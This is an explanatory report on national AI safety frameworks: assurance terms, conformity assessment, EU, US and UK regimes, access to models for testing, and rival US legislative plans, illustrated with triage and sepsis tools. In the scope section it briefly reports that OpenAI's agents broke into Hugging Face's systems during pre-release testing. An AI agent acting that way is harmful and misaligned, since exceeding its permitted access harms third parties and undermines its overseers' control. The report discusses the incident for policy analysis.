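# National AI safety frameworks: standards, assurance, learning from incidents, and shared measures of harm and liability

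## What a national AI safety framework is, and the terms it uses

A national AI safety framework is the set of rules, standards, checking bodies and reporting channels that a country uses to decide whether AI systems are safe enough and to find out when they are not. It usually combines hard law, meaning statutes and regulations, with soft law, such as technical standards and codes of conduct, which are not binding unless a law or contract refers to them. The mix differs a good deal between the European Union, Britain and the United States.

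An AI system is software or a machine that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of objectives. An AI model is the trained component inside a system, as GPT-4 was in ChatGPT. The developer builds a model or system, and the deployer puts it to use. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### Why a country needs one

Most people who rely on an AI system cannot check it. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government advisory body, divides this problem into two parts. Someone must reliably assess whether a system deserves trust, and the findings must reach buyers, users and regulators in a form they can use. If either step fails, people trust systems they shouldn't or avoid trustworthy ones.

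Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to American hospitals, also sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. Epic reported an accuracy score of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, cite a video call with Epic as the source for Epic's figures. They tested the model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and got scores of 0.82 to 0.92.

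The maker's accuracy score held up, but it wasn't the number a hospital most needed, and a buyer could not have used it to work out the following results. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, depending on the site. The alarm threshold needed to catch that share of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another.

A company's own safety policy offers limited protection because the company writes it, judges whether it has kept to it, and can change it. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the administration had not said how it would monitor them. The same report compares this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national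 standards.

Ethical principles also fall short, because they don't specify what to test. Britain has five for AI, which roughly cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. Nobody can test a product for fairness until someone decides which groups to compare, which kind of error to measure, and how large a difference is too large. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) treats principles as the "what" and leaves the "how" to standards and assurance. Assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system or its developer is.

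### A triage tool from design to retirement

A triage tool, for example, uses a patient's age, vital signs and complaint on arrival at an emergency department to suggest to the nurse how soon a doctor should see them. Singapore has one called the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP). The EU AI Act includes emergency patient triage in *Annex III*, its list of high-risk uses. The AI lifecycle is the series of stages the tool goes through, during which evidence about its safety passes from one party to another.

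At the design stage, the developer chooses what the tool will predict. SERP estimates the risk of death, while another tool might predict admission to intensive care or the urgency grade that an experienced nurse would have given. The choice matters because a tool that predicts the risk of death could put a patient with a dislocated shoulder very far down the queue. The developer has a record of what the tool predicts, which the hospital needs before buying it and the nurse needs before relying on a score.

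The developer also holds the evidence about whose records the model was trained on, which hospitals they came from, and which inputs the model relies on. Epic's first sepsis model, from 2018, used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected those suspicions. Wong and colleagues list this as one possible reason the model did poorly when outsiders tested it.

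Everyone downstream wants the test results, but published evidence on AI triage is limited. *From Conventional to Intelligent Triage*, a 2026 research review, found that most studies used past records from a single hospital and that only three compared the AI directly with conventional triage scales. Some of the missing evidence is hard to gather before release. The SERP tool did well in two studies on past records, but its researchers judged a randomised trial before launch unfeasible because staff see the tool's score and then use their own judgement, which complicates a blinded comparison. They considered evaluating it during use instead, an approach that *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* (2025) defends.

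At release, the hospital becomes the deployer. Its managers need the developer's evidence in a form they can read, and the regulator needs it in more detail. Neither was present when the developer made its choices. The *AI RMF Core* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that those in charge of one part of the lifecycle often cannot fully see or control the others.

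Once the tool is in use, the hospital knows much that the developer doesn't. It has evidence of which scores the nurses overrode, which patients got worse in the waiting room, and whether staff have begun to follow the tool against their own judgement. Researchers call this last habit automation bias, and *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage*, a 2026 review, lists it as a persistent risk. The developer, the regulator and the next hospital to buy the tool see none of this evidence unless the hospital shares it.

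Results in use can be better or worse than test results. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, another 2026 review, found that only eight of its 20 studies looked at tools in live or prospective settings. Where researchers followed tools across several sites, the tools performed worse than they had on past records, yet deaths among high-risk patients still fell. Post-market monitoring means collecting such evidence after release and acting on it. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, for instance when the tool graded a heart attack as routine and nobody caught the error in time. If a nurse catches the error in time, the event is a near miss.

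Retiring old AI models gets little attention, and the evidence needed to decide when to do it can arrive late. More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model in August 2025. Wong and colleagues found that the second version was better on every measure at all four health systems studied. Hospitals needed that comparison to decide whether to drop the old model, but it was not published until February 2026, more than three years after the second version came out.

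Patients have almost none of the evidence at any stage. The CDEI roadmap sets a modest goal for them, which is that they should understand enough about the use of AI in decisions that affect them to exercise their rights.

### Standard, conformity assessment, certification, accreditation

People often use these four words loosely. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, defines them exactly. The triage tool illustrates how they relate.

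A standard is an agreed document that sets requirements or methods, voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The UK government guidance explains why standards matter: "without standards we have advice, not assurance". One standard might define under-triage, which means grading a patient as less urgent than they are. Another might specify how to test for it, and a third might set the highest acceptable rate. Some standards apply to the organisation rather than the product. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how a company manages its AI work, so a developer could meet it and still sell a mediocre triage tool.

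Conformity assessment is the demonstration that stated requirements are met. If the standard lets the tool under-triage at most two in every hundred critically ill patients, someone tests whether the tool stays within that limit. An audit is one way of doing conformity assessment, in which someone systematically examines a system or organisation against criteria that the parties fixed beforehand. The British guidance at one point reserves the term "conformity assessment" for independent bodies, but in the ISO/IEC sense it also covers a developer testing its own tool.

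If the developer passes its own test and says so in writing, it has made a declaration. If an independent body issues the statement, it is certification. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent. The laboratory that tested the triage tool can therefore be accredited, but the tool cannot. Accreditors are the last level in this chain, and according to ISO/IEC their authority can come from government, contracts or market acceptance. In Britain, the government has appointed the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) as the only national accreditation body.

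A certificate carries no legal guarantee of its own, and it covers only a defined object. With AI, the certified object can differ from the one in use. All four health systems in the sepsis study tuned Epic's model on their own past patients before switching it on, so a certificate for the model as Epic supplied it would not have covered the version any of them used. Certifiers handle change through surveillance, which here means repeating the checks for as long as the certificate lasts. They can suspend or withdraw a certificate when the product no longer meets the requirements.

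### Who does the checking

A first-party check comes from whoever makes or provides the thing being checked. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in it, such as a hospital thinking of buying it. A third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in it.

ISO/IEC classifies an audit by who controls it, so if the triage company hires an outside consultant to audit its tool and directs the work, the audit is still first-party. The ISO/IEC vocabulary counts regulators that enforce product law for consumers as second parties, because they represent users, whereas NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* gives government its own category.

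CDEI argued that first- and second-party checks will often fail to earn trust because the companies in the supply chain have business interests in the result. That argument is hard to dispute for developers but fits hospitals less well. The sepsis study was in effect a second-party check, since most of its researchers worked at the health systems using the model, and it produced the site-by-site figures that buyers lacked. The bigger obstacles for hospitals are willingness and capacity. The study took sixteen researchers and months of data, and according to the paper, hospitals commonly adopt such tools without validating them. Third-party checking is attractive partly because one competent laboratory can do work that hundreds of hospitals won't do separately. But it can't show a hospital how the tool performs on its own patients, which is why the study recommends that every buyer validate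 locally.

### Two kinds of interoperability

A developer that sells its triage tool in Britain, France and Canada faces three sets of rules. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) cite datasets of more than 200 American AI laws and regulations and more than 1,400 AI-related standards worldwide, and describe firms that no longer know which to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance.

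Regulatory interoperability is deliberate overlap and consistency between rules, so that work done under one counts under another. If the French and British regulators both accept the same test of under-triage, the developer only has to run it once. A crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another, shows where this is possible. Mutual recognition goes further, with one country agreeing to accept another's test results or certificates. The aims include making it easier to trade and for new firms to enter the market, and Faveri and colleagues add the aim of stopping international firms from shopping around for the most convenient regulator.

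Technical interoperability is the ability of separate systems to exchange and use each other's data. The triage tool needs it to read the hospital's electronic records, and a framework needs it to combine incident reports from fifty hospitals in one searchable database. The two kinds of interoperability are independent, so two countries can agree on every rule and still keep their incident records in incompatible formats.

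### Where the parts came from

Most of these terms and practices predate AI. Assurance as a paid service comes from accounting, where an outside auditor examines a company's books so that investors don't have to take the company's word for them. CDEI adopted the accounting profession's five elements of an engagement: three parties (the one responsible, the one checking and the one relying on the check), an agreed subject, suitable criteria, enough evidence of the right kind, and a conclusion. Certification terms come from product safety, and the ISO/IEC vocabulary developed from terms for certifying ordinary manufactured goods. Accounts and goods such as kettles are easier to check than AI systems because they change little after inspection.

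The 2021 roadmap was an early attempt to plan a whole national market for AI assurance. CDEI found that the parts of such a market existed but were badly fragmented, and called for work on demand, supply, standards, professional skills, regulation and independent research. It also warned of "ethics washing", in which companies buy the checks that make them look good. Britain published a further roadmap in 2025.

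The United States took a different route. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which Congress had ordered in 2020, is a voluntary guide for organisations in any sector. Despite its name it is not a national framework in the sense above, since nobody has to follow it and no body checks whether anyone does. Its core is four functions, which a hospital could apply to the triage tool as follows:

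- **Govern:** decide who answers for the tool, how much risk the hospital will accept, and how it would switch the tool off safely.
- **Map:** work out the setting, including who comes through the door, what the tool is for and whom an error would hurt. This ends in a first decision on whether to go ahead at all.
- **Measure:** test the tool before use and regularly afterwards, and write down the risks that the hospital cannot measure.
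- **Manage:** act on the results, for example by recalibrating the tool or withdrawing it.

In NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the Govern function applies across the other three, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST stresses that the framework's actions are not a checklist. The framework is under revision. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

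Both documents left testing to companies and the testers they hired. From late 2023, governments began testing the most advanced models themselves. Britain set up what it calls the first state-backed body for advanced AI safety, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and Canada launched its own institute in November 2024. The American institute, created at NIST under President Biden, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was called CAISI until autumn 2026, when an executive order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. NIST's website describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. By November 2026 it had no permanent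 head and, as ABC News reported, had stopped publishing its research.

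## What a national framework must contain

CAISI and AISI test models, which is only one of the jobs in a national framework. A framework needs eight parts: a scope, duties, a standard of adequacy, independent checking, an authority that can examine models and stop a release, a channel for reporting incidents, consequences for breach, and a procedure for revision. The European Union has some version of all eight in law, although it has postponed many of the duties. The United States and Britain each lack several.

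### Scope, duties and the standard of adequacy

A framework's scope determines who must follow its rules. For frontier AI, lawmakers have mostly defined scope by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of word fragments in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion fragments takes about 10²⁶ FLOP.

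*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the EU AI Act sets its training compute threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations and a draft American bill sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Compute appeals to lawmakers because developers can measure it and know the figure before training starts. But developers can stay just under the threshold, better algorithms get more out of the same compute, and later fine-tuning can add abilities with far less compute than the threshold. De Mooy would keep compute as a first screen and follow it with tests for dangerous capabilities.

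Some rules add a test of company size to spare small firms. New York's RAISE Act puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington policy group, proposes covering developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A developer that spent only $60 million would be exempt, however capable its model. ARI wants the regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities.

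The US federal government has no public threshold for which models are covered. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told officials to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mentions no other ability in that test. On that wording, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

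The testing framework that officials then wrote may reach further, but the administration has decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risks". The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and so would exempt the Chinese releases that worry US officials most.

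De Mooy accepts that the tests should stay secret. But the American government has long published export-control thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. AI developers could likewise be told which thresholds apply to them without being shown the tests.

Rules that begin at public release also miss harm that occurs before it. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing that involved an unreleased model. A pre-release review might have come months too late. ARI's plan therefore counts a company's internal use of a model as deployment.

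A framework must also assign duties to specific parties. Frontier rules place nearly every duty on the developer, because only the developer can test a model before release or guard its parameters against theft. For a product like the triage tool, the hospital also needs a duty to record and report problems, because much of the evidence about the tool comes from the hospital.

The EU AI Act gives duties to deployers of high-risk systems as well as to the companies that supply them. The first of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect six days earlier, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). De Mooy raises a harder case, in which agents built on several models call one another's tools and pass data along. Every developer may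 have met its obligations while no one is responsible for the combined system, so De Mooy wants whoever assembles and runs such a system to have duties too.

A developer can comply with a law and still be unsafe if the law doesn't define how much safety is enough. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to publish a safety framework describing which dangers they test for and how they will respond. ARI calls these laws necessary steps that don't guarantee an adequate framework. For example, a company could promise to delay any model that "significantly" helps an amateur make a nerve agent, without defining "significantly". If the law only requires publication, a regulator has little basis to object.

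ARI proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards in five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, which includes loss of human control. For each, the developer would have to explain how it tests, why those tests suffice, which results trigger a response, and when it will notify the government. The regulator would update the standards on a fixed cycle. It could loosen technical requirements if better methods gave the same protection, but it could never lower the public's margin of safety. Enforcing that limit would require measuring the margin, which has no agreed unit.

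### Checking, access and the power to stop a release

ARI separates two kinds of assurance. Compliance assurance checks whether a developer follows its own framework, and adequacy assurance checks whether that framework meets the federal minimum. Without compliance assurance, nobody outside the company knows whether it keeps its promises. Adequacy assurance is also needed because a company can keep promises that are too weak.

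Assessors also need to examine both the models and the company. By testing a model, they can find that it crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing. They can also find, by inspecting the company, that it never ran the test. Illinois has gone furthest among American states. Its law is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

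Findings are of limited use unless an authority can act on them. Articles 92 and 93 of the EU AI Act let the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The three state laws have no comparable power in common.

The American federal government has held back AI models without a statute defining when it may do so. De Mooy lists two cases: a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models in summer 2026, which officials imposed through an export-control order, and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Businesses that had built on Anthropic's models learned without warning that a government decision could cut off a supplier, and there was no published process for reinstatement. About 100 organisations have early access to powerful models, also with no published criteria for who receives it.

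So the US government has this power in practice but lacks a procedure for using it. De Mooy asks for a maximum review period, release by default when it ends, written reasons for any restriction, and an appeal to a different authority. Executive Order 14409 includes none of these except the figure of "up to 30 days". It also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if a review ran over.

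### Incidents, penalties and revision

Without a system for reporting incidents, a government learns of failures when a company chooses to disclose them or a journalist finds out. The United States began building a federal reporting system in October 2026. *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the president set up a task force after meeting AI executives. On 9 October the task force said that developers must report security incidents. One of its vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build the reporting system.

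It isn't clear what law a company would break by failing to report an incident. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that their first official meeting, on 15 October, included no discussion of new laws or rules. The meeting also built on the White House Accord, a pledge by AI chief executives that Trump has called "morally binding". The state laws, by contrast, require companies to report incidents.

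Maximum penalties differ widely. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the law's revenue threshold. The EU AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European maximum for the same company is roughly fifteen times New York's, and for a company with $20 billion in revenue it is about $600 million. A $1 million fine will not change when a frontier developer releases a model. It may still matter because it puts the violation on the public record, but a legislature that wants the fine to deter violations financially needs to set the maximum as a percentage of revenue.

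Finally, a framework needs a way to change its rules. Compute thresholds lose their meaning as algorithms improve, and unlisted dangers may appear. The EU AI Act lets the Commission adjust the compute threshold without returning to the legislature, but larger changes need a full amendment. The Commission proposed one such amendment, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, and it took effect eight months later, with less than a week to spare. ARI prefers fixed review cycles and would have its whole regime expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Expiry forces a review, but it also means opponents can end the regime just by keeping Congress from acting.

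### The frameworks side by side

| Part | European Union | US federal practice | US state laws | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Listed high-risk uses, and general-purpose models with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models the NSA director designates on classified tests | Large frontier developers; over $500m revenue in New York | No frontier AI statute |
| Duties | On suppliers and deployers; high-risk duties postponed | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Voluntary sharing of models |
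| Standard of adequacy | Technical standards and a code of practice | Unpublished | Largely the developer's own framework | Five broad principles |
| Independent checking | Outside bodies for some high-risk systems, self-checks for most; the Commission can evaluate models | Officials from several agencies | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | AISI, with the developer's consent |
| Access and power to stop | The Commission can demand access and require withdrawal | No dedicated statute; export controls in one case | No shared power to block a release | AISI cannot compel access |
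| Incident channel | Legal duty to report serious incidents | Task force demands reports; system under construction | Legal duty | No AI-specific duty on frontier developers |
| Consequences | For general-purpose models, up to 3% of turnover or €15m | None in the executive order | Up to $1m for a first violation in New York | None for refusing AISI |
| Revision | The Commission can move the compute line; bigger changes need legislation | Officials can change the framework privately | New state legislation | Government policy |

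The European column looks the most complete, but much of it is untested. The postponed duties do not yet protect a hospital that buys a triage tool today. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, suppliers will also carry out their own conformity assessments. Harmonised standards, the European documents meant to set out what compliance involves, also have problems.

India and Australia have chosen lighter measures. The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, published by the electronics ministry in November 2025, advise against a separate AI law for now and rely on existing statutes and voluntary measures. They also recommend a national database of AI incidents, so India would build incident reporting before most other parts of a national framework. Australia's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) covers only the use of AI by federal, state and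 territory governments. It could shape what a public hospital asks of a supplier, but a developer that sells nothing to government can ignore it.

### AISI's seventeen days without access

Britain's AISI has skilled testers but no legal power to make companies share models, and only legislation could change this (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It relied on goodwill, which worked well until the arrangement failed for a while in autumn 2026. Companies had usually let AISI test models before release, and those tests found dozens of vulnerabilities.

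*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

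On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed itself, and The Straits Times carried the news in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption may have been longer or shorter than seventeen days, which is the interval between the two newspaper reports. The American official also said the policy had applied to every new frontier model. If so, AISI's early access had depended on Washington's timetable well before September.

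No British rule covered the loss of access, so the government had no order to enforce and no court to go to. It regained access because another government reversed its decision. AISI could still test models once they were on sale, but by then customers would already have any dangerous ability it found.

A statute would help somewhat. Parliament could forbid the sale of an untested frontier model in Britain, which would force a company to weigh the British market against a request from the White House. But Parliament could not easily make an American company hand over a model it did not plan to sell in Britain. The EU's powers have a similar limit.

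### Rival plans for the United States

OpenAI and ARI have both published plans for a federal law. Both want published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside checks, and both reject a blanket exemption from liability. They disagree about who should decide whether a model is safe enough.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress build on the requirements that SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 share. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year. Once the federal testing centre had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to be evaluated there before public release. The centre could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, publish the findings and explain its response.

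ARI would give the government final authority. Federal examiners would test models and inspect each developer from the start, as Federal Reserve supervisors monitor the largest banks. Named senior officials could order a company to halt development, internal use or release. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

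The wording of incident reporting requirements matters. Under OpenAI's plan, companies would report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". Read literally, that might not cover the Hugging Face breach, since the agents were still in testing. Outside assessors would examine internal use periodically, but that is slower than incident reporting. ARI's definition of deployment avoids this gap in reporting.

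The two plans also treat state law differently. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that cover the same frontier risks once a full federal framework exists. ARI's plan would let states go further than federal law, and complying with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | ARI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act |
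|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standards | Legal duties modelled on state laws; the federal centre develops safety standards | Federal minimum for every safety framework | Uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incidents and catastrophic risk |
| Who assesses | Federal centre, hired auditors and certified assessors | Government examiners first, accredited private ones later | Independent auditors |
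| Stopping a release | The developer decides | Emergency orders under court review | Not a feature of the sponsors' published summary |
| State law | Override on frontier safety | States may go further | Aims to avoid a patchwork of state rules |

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the main House bill. It came out of a broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released earlier (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte introduced the narrower bill on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Trahan. Its requirements vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin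 offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan wants the oversight run by a civilian agency, which Congress can question, instead of the intelligence agencies.

After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee session in September to amend the bill with rules on containing models during testing (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were asking their leaders for a vote on a separate AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the midterm elections concerned electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

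Congress had not set a federal standard by early December. Any bill it doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

The White House, by contrast, has been considering industry self-regulation. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the Super Intelligence Force, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, as Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. In such a body, companies write and police their own rules, usually under a government agency. ARI explicitly rules this out. Its private examiners would write no rules, and only the government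 could accredit them or impose a penalty. The task force's 120 days run out in mid-February 2027.

### A list or a sequence

One objection to these blueprints, and to any list of eight parts, is that some parts must be in place before others can work. Auditors need a standard to audit against, and whoever writes that standard needs staff. If a legislature enacts every part on the same day, it may get audits in name only.

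The objection is right that nobody can certify a developer's safeguards as adequate until an authority has defined adequacy. Both blueprints accept this. OpenAI would make the federal centre's evaluations mandatory only after giving the centre permanent legal status, money, hiring powers and access to classified computers. ARI would have government examiners do all the work in the first phase, because it sees no healthy market of private examiners yet. In the second phase, a private examiner would work alongside the government in each area of risk. In the third, two private examiners would do most of the work, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government.

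Compliance checks can begin before there is a common standard, because an auditor can determine whether a developer kept the promises in its published framework. In 2028, for example, an Illinois auditor could find out whether a developer ran the tests it had promised and acted on the results. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection need even less preparation, since a government can start with a reporting address and a few people to read the reports.

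A bigger worry is that the sequence stalls at its first step. CAISSI is small and has no permanent head. The mandatory evaluations OpenAI proposes would start once the centre had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", but the plan does not specify who would decide when that is. If the centre missed its deadline on a model after that because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore make the requirement ineffective by underfunding the centre, without repealing it.

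ARI guards against one version of this problem. Before any work moved to private examiners, an official named in the statute would have to certify, on fixed criteria, that they were ready, and the government would always keep a share of the work. But ARI depends even more on public hiring, because it needs federal examiners for every covered developer in all five areas from the start. ARI's sequence seems the safer of the two, provided that Congress funds it. Without that funding, developers would have strict duties but nobody would check their compliance.

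### The case for voluntary frameworks

Speed is the strongest point in favour of a voluntary framework. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and officials presented the finished framework to the leading companies on 4 August, nine weeks later. The FRONTIER Act has taken longer and is still not law. Officials can also revise a voluntary arrangement as soon as the technology changes.

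Supporters also fear that a mandatory review would turn into licensing, in which nobody may publish a model without a permit. Large companies have the money to wait for a permit, which small companies often lack. The executive order addresses this fear by stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

The order has not ended that fear. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Smaller and open-source developers worry that customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval. De Mooy suspects that the large companies cooperate because resisting would hurt them more. Under that kind of pressure, a voluntary system can burden developers much as licensing does, but without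 the published criteria and appeals that a licensing law would normally include.

Flexibility also has a drawback, which affected AISI in September. Officials can withdraw a flexible arrangement in a week, as quickly as they can improve it. The need for the companies' consent also limits the terms. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order settled on 30. Whether 30 days is long enough to find a dangerous ability is a technical question, but the number appears to have come from a negotiation.

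Voluntary testing is still useful. It gave Britain three years of experience with frontier models that it could not otherwise have had, and a government with no statute is better off with voluntary access than with none. But it has worked best as a first step while a legislature prepares a law. It is much weaker as a permanent arrangement, because the developer most likely to refuse a test may be the one with something to hide.

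## How standards are written, given legal force and matched across countries

When a law requires AI systems to be tested, legislatures mostly leave standards bodies and government laboratories to write the tests. As a result, a good deal of AI policy ends up in technical drafts that few people read.

### From "be robust" to a pass mark

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of robustness. For an emergency triage tool, that could mean coping with a mistyped pulse, a missing blood pressure reading, or a flu season that changes the mix of patients. A requirement makes the principle specific enough to test a product against. It might state that the tool must still recognise critically ill patients when some of their vital signs are missing.

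The requirement then needs a test method. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, sets out a sequence of steps that suits most AI products. Evaluators first decide why they are testing, because the purpose shapes every later decision. They define what they want to measure (the construct) and note what they are leaving out. They then choose the test items and the scoring, and explain why those items reflect the construct.

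A test can easily measure the wrong construct. In a real emergency department, vital signs go missing when a patient is collapsing and the staff have no hands free, so a hospital needs to know how the tool handles those patients. A tester could instead take the records of 500 critically ill patients, delete a tenth of the vital signs at random, and count how often the tool grades someone as less urgent than they are. Because the gaps are random, this test would measure how the tool handles missing data in general, not how it handles the patients most likely to have it.

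The last step is to set the pass mark. Suppose the standard allows the tool to under-triage at most 2% of critically ill patients, and the tool under-triages 8 of the 500, or 1.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.7% to 3.1%. The tool passes if only the measured rate has to be within the limit, but fails if the whole interval has to be below it. With 5,000 patients and the same measured rate, the interval runs from about 1.3% to just under 2%, and the tool passes either way. The standard therefore needs to specify how to treat uncertainty, or a company can improve its chances of passing by choosing the size of its test.

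The 2% limit depends on how many missed patients a society will accept in return for the tool's benefits, which no measurement can determine. The NAAIMES guidance does not cover how to interpret results, but it recommends a baseline such as human performance, without which nobody can tell whether a score of 10% is good or bad. A standard could set the limit at the rate at which experienced nurses under-triage, but someone would still have to decide that matching nurses is good enough.

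Even the methods for testing AI are unsettled. In September 2026 Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards, asked for evidence on which AI testing problems its new Centre for AI Measurement should take up first. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, points out that a prospective user needs to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its results, and how far those results apply in the user's own setting.

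### Certifying the company or testing the product

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is probably the best-known AI standard. It is a management-system standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, and it contains no test of this kind. Its main clauses cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. An auditor checks that the company assesses its risks, gives people clear responsibilities, reviews its own performance and corrects what goes wrong. The company decides what to monitor and measure, and which parts of its business the certificate will cover.

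An auditor would therefore check whether the triage company has a procedure for testing robustness and follows it. If the company had set its own under-triage limit at 10% and stayed within it, little in the standard would stop the auditor from certifying the company. A product standard would instead set the same limit for every supplier.

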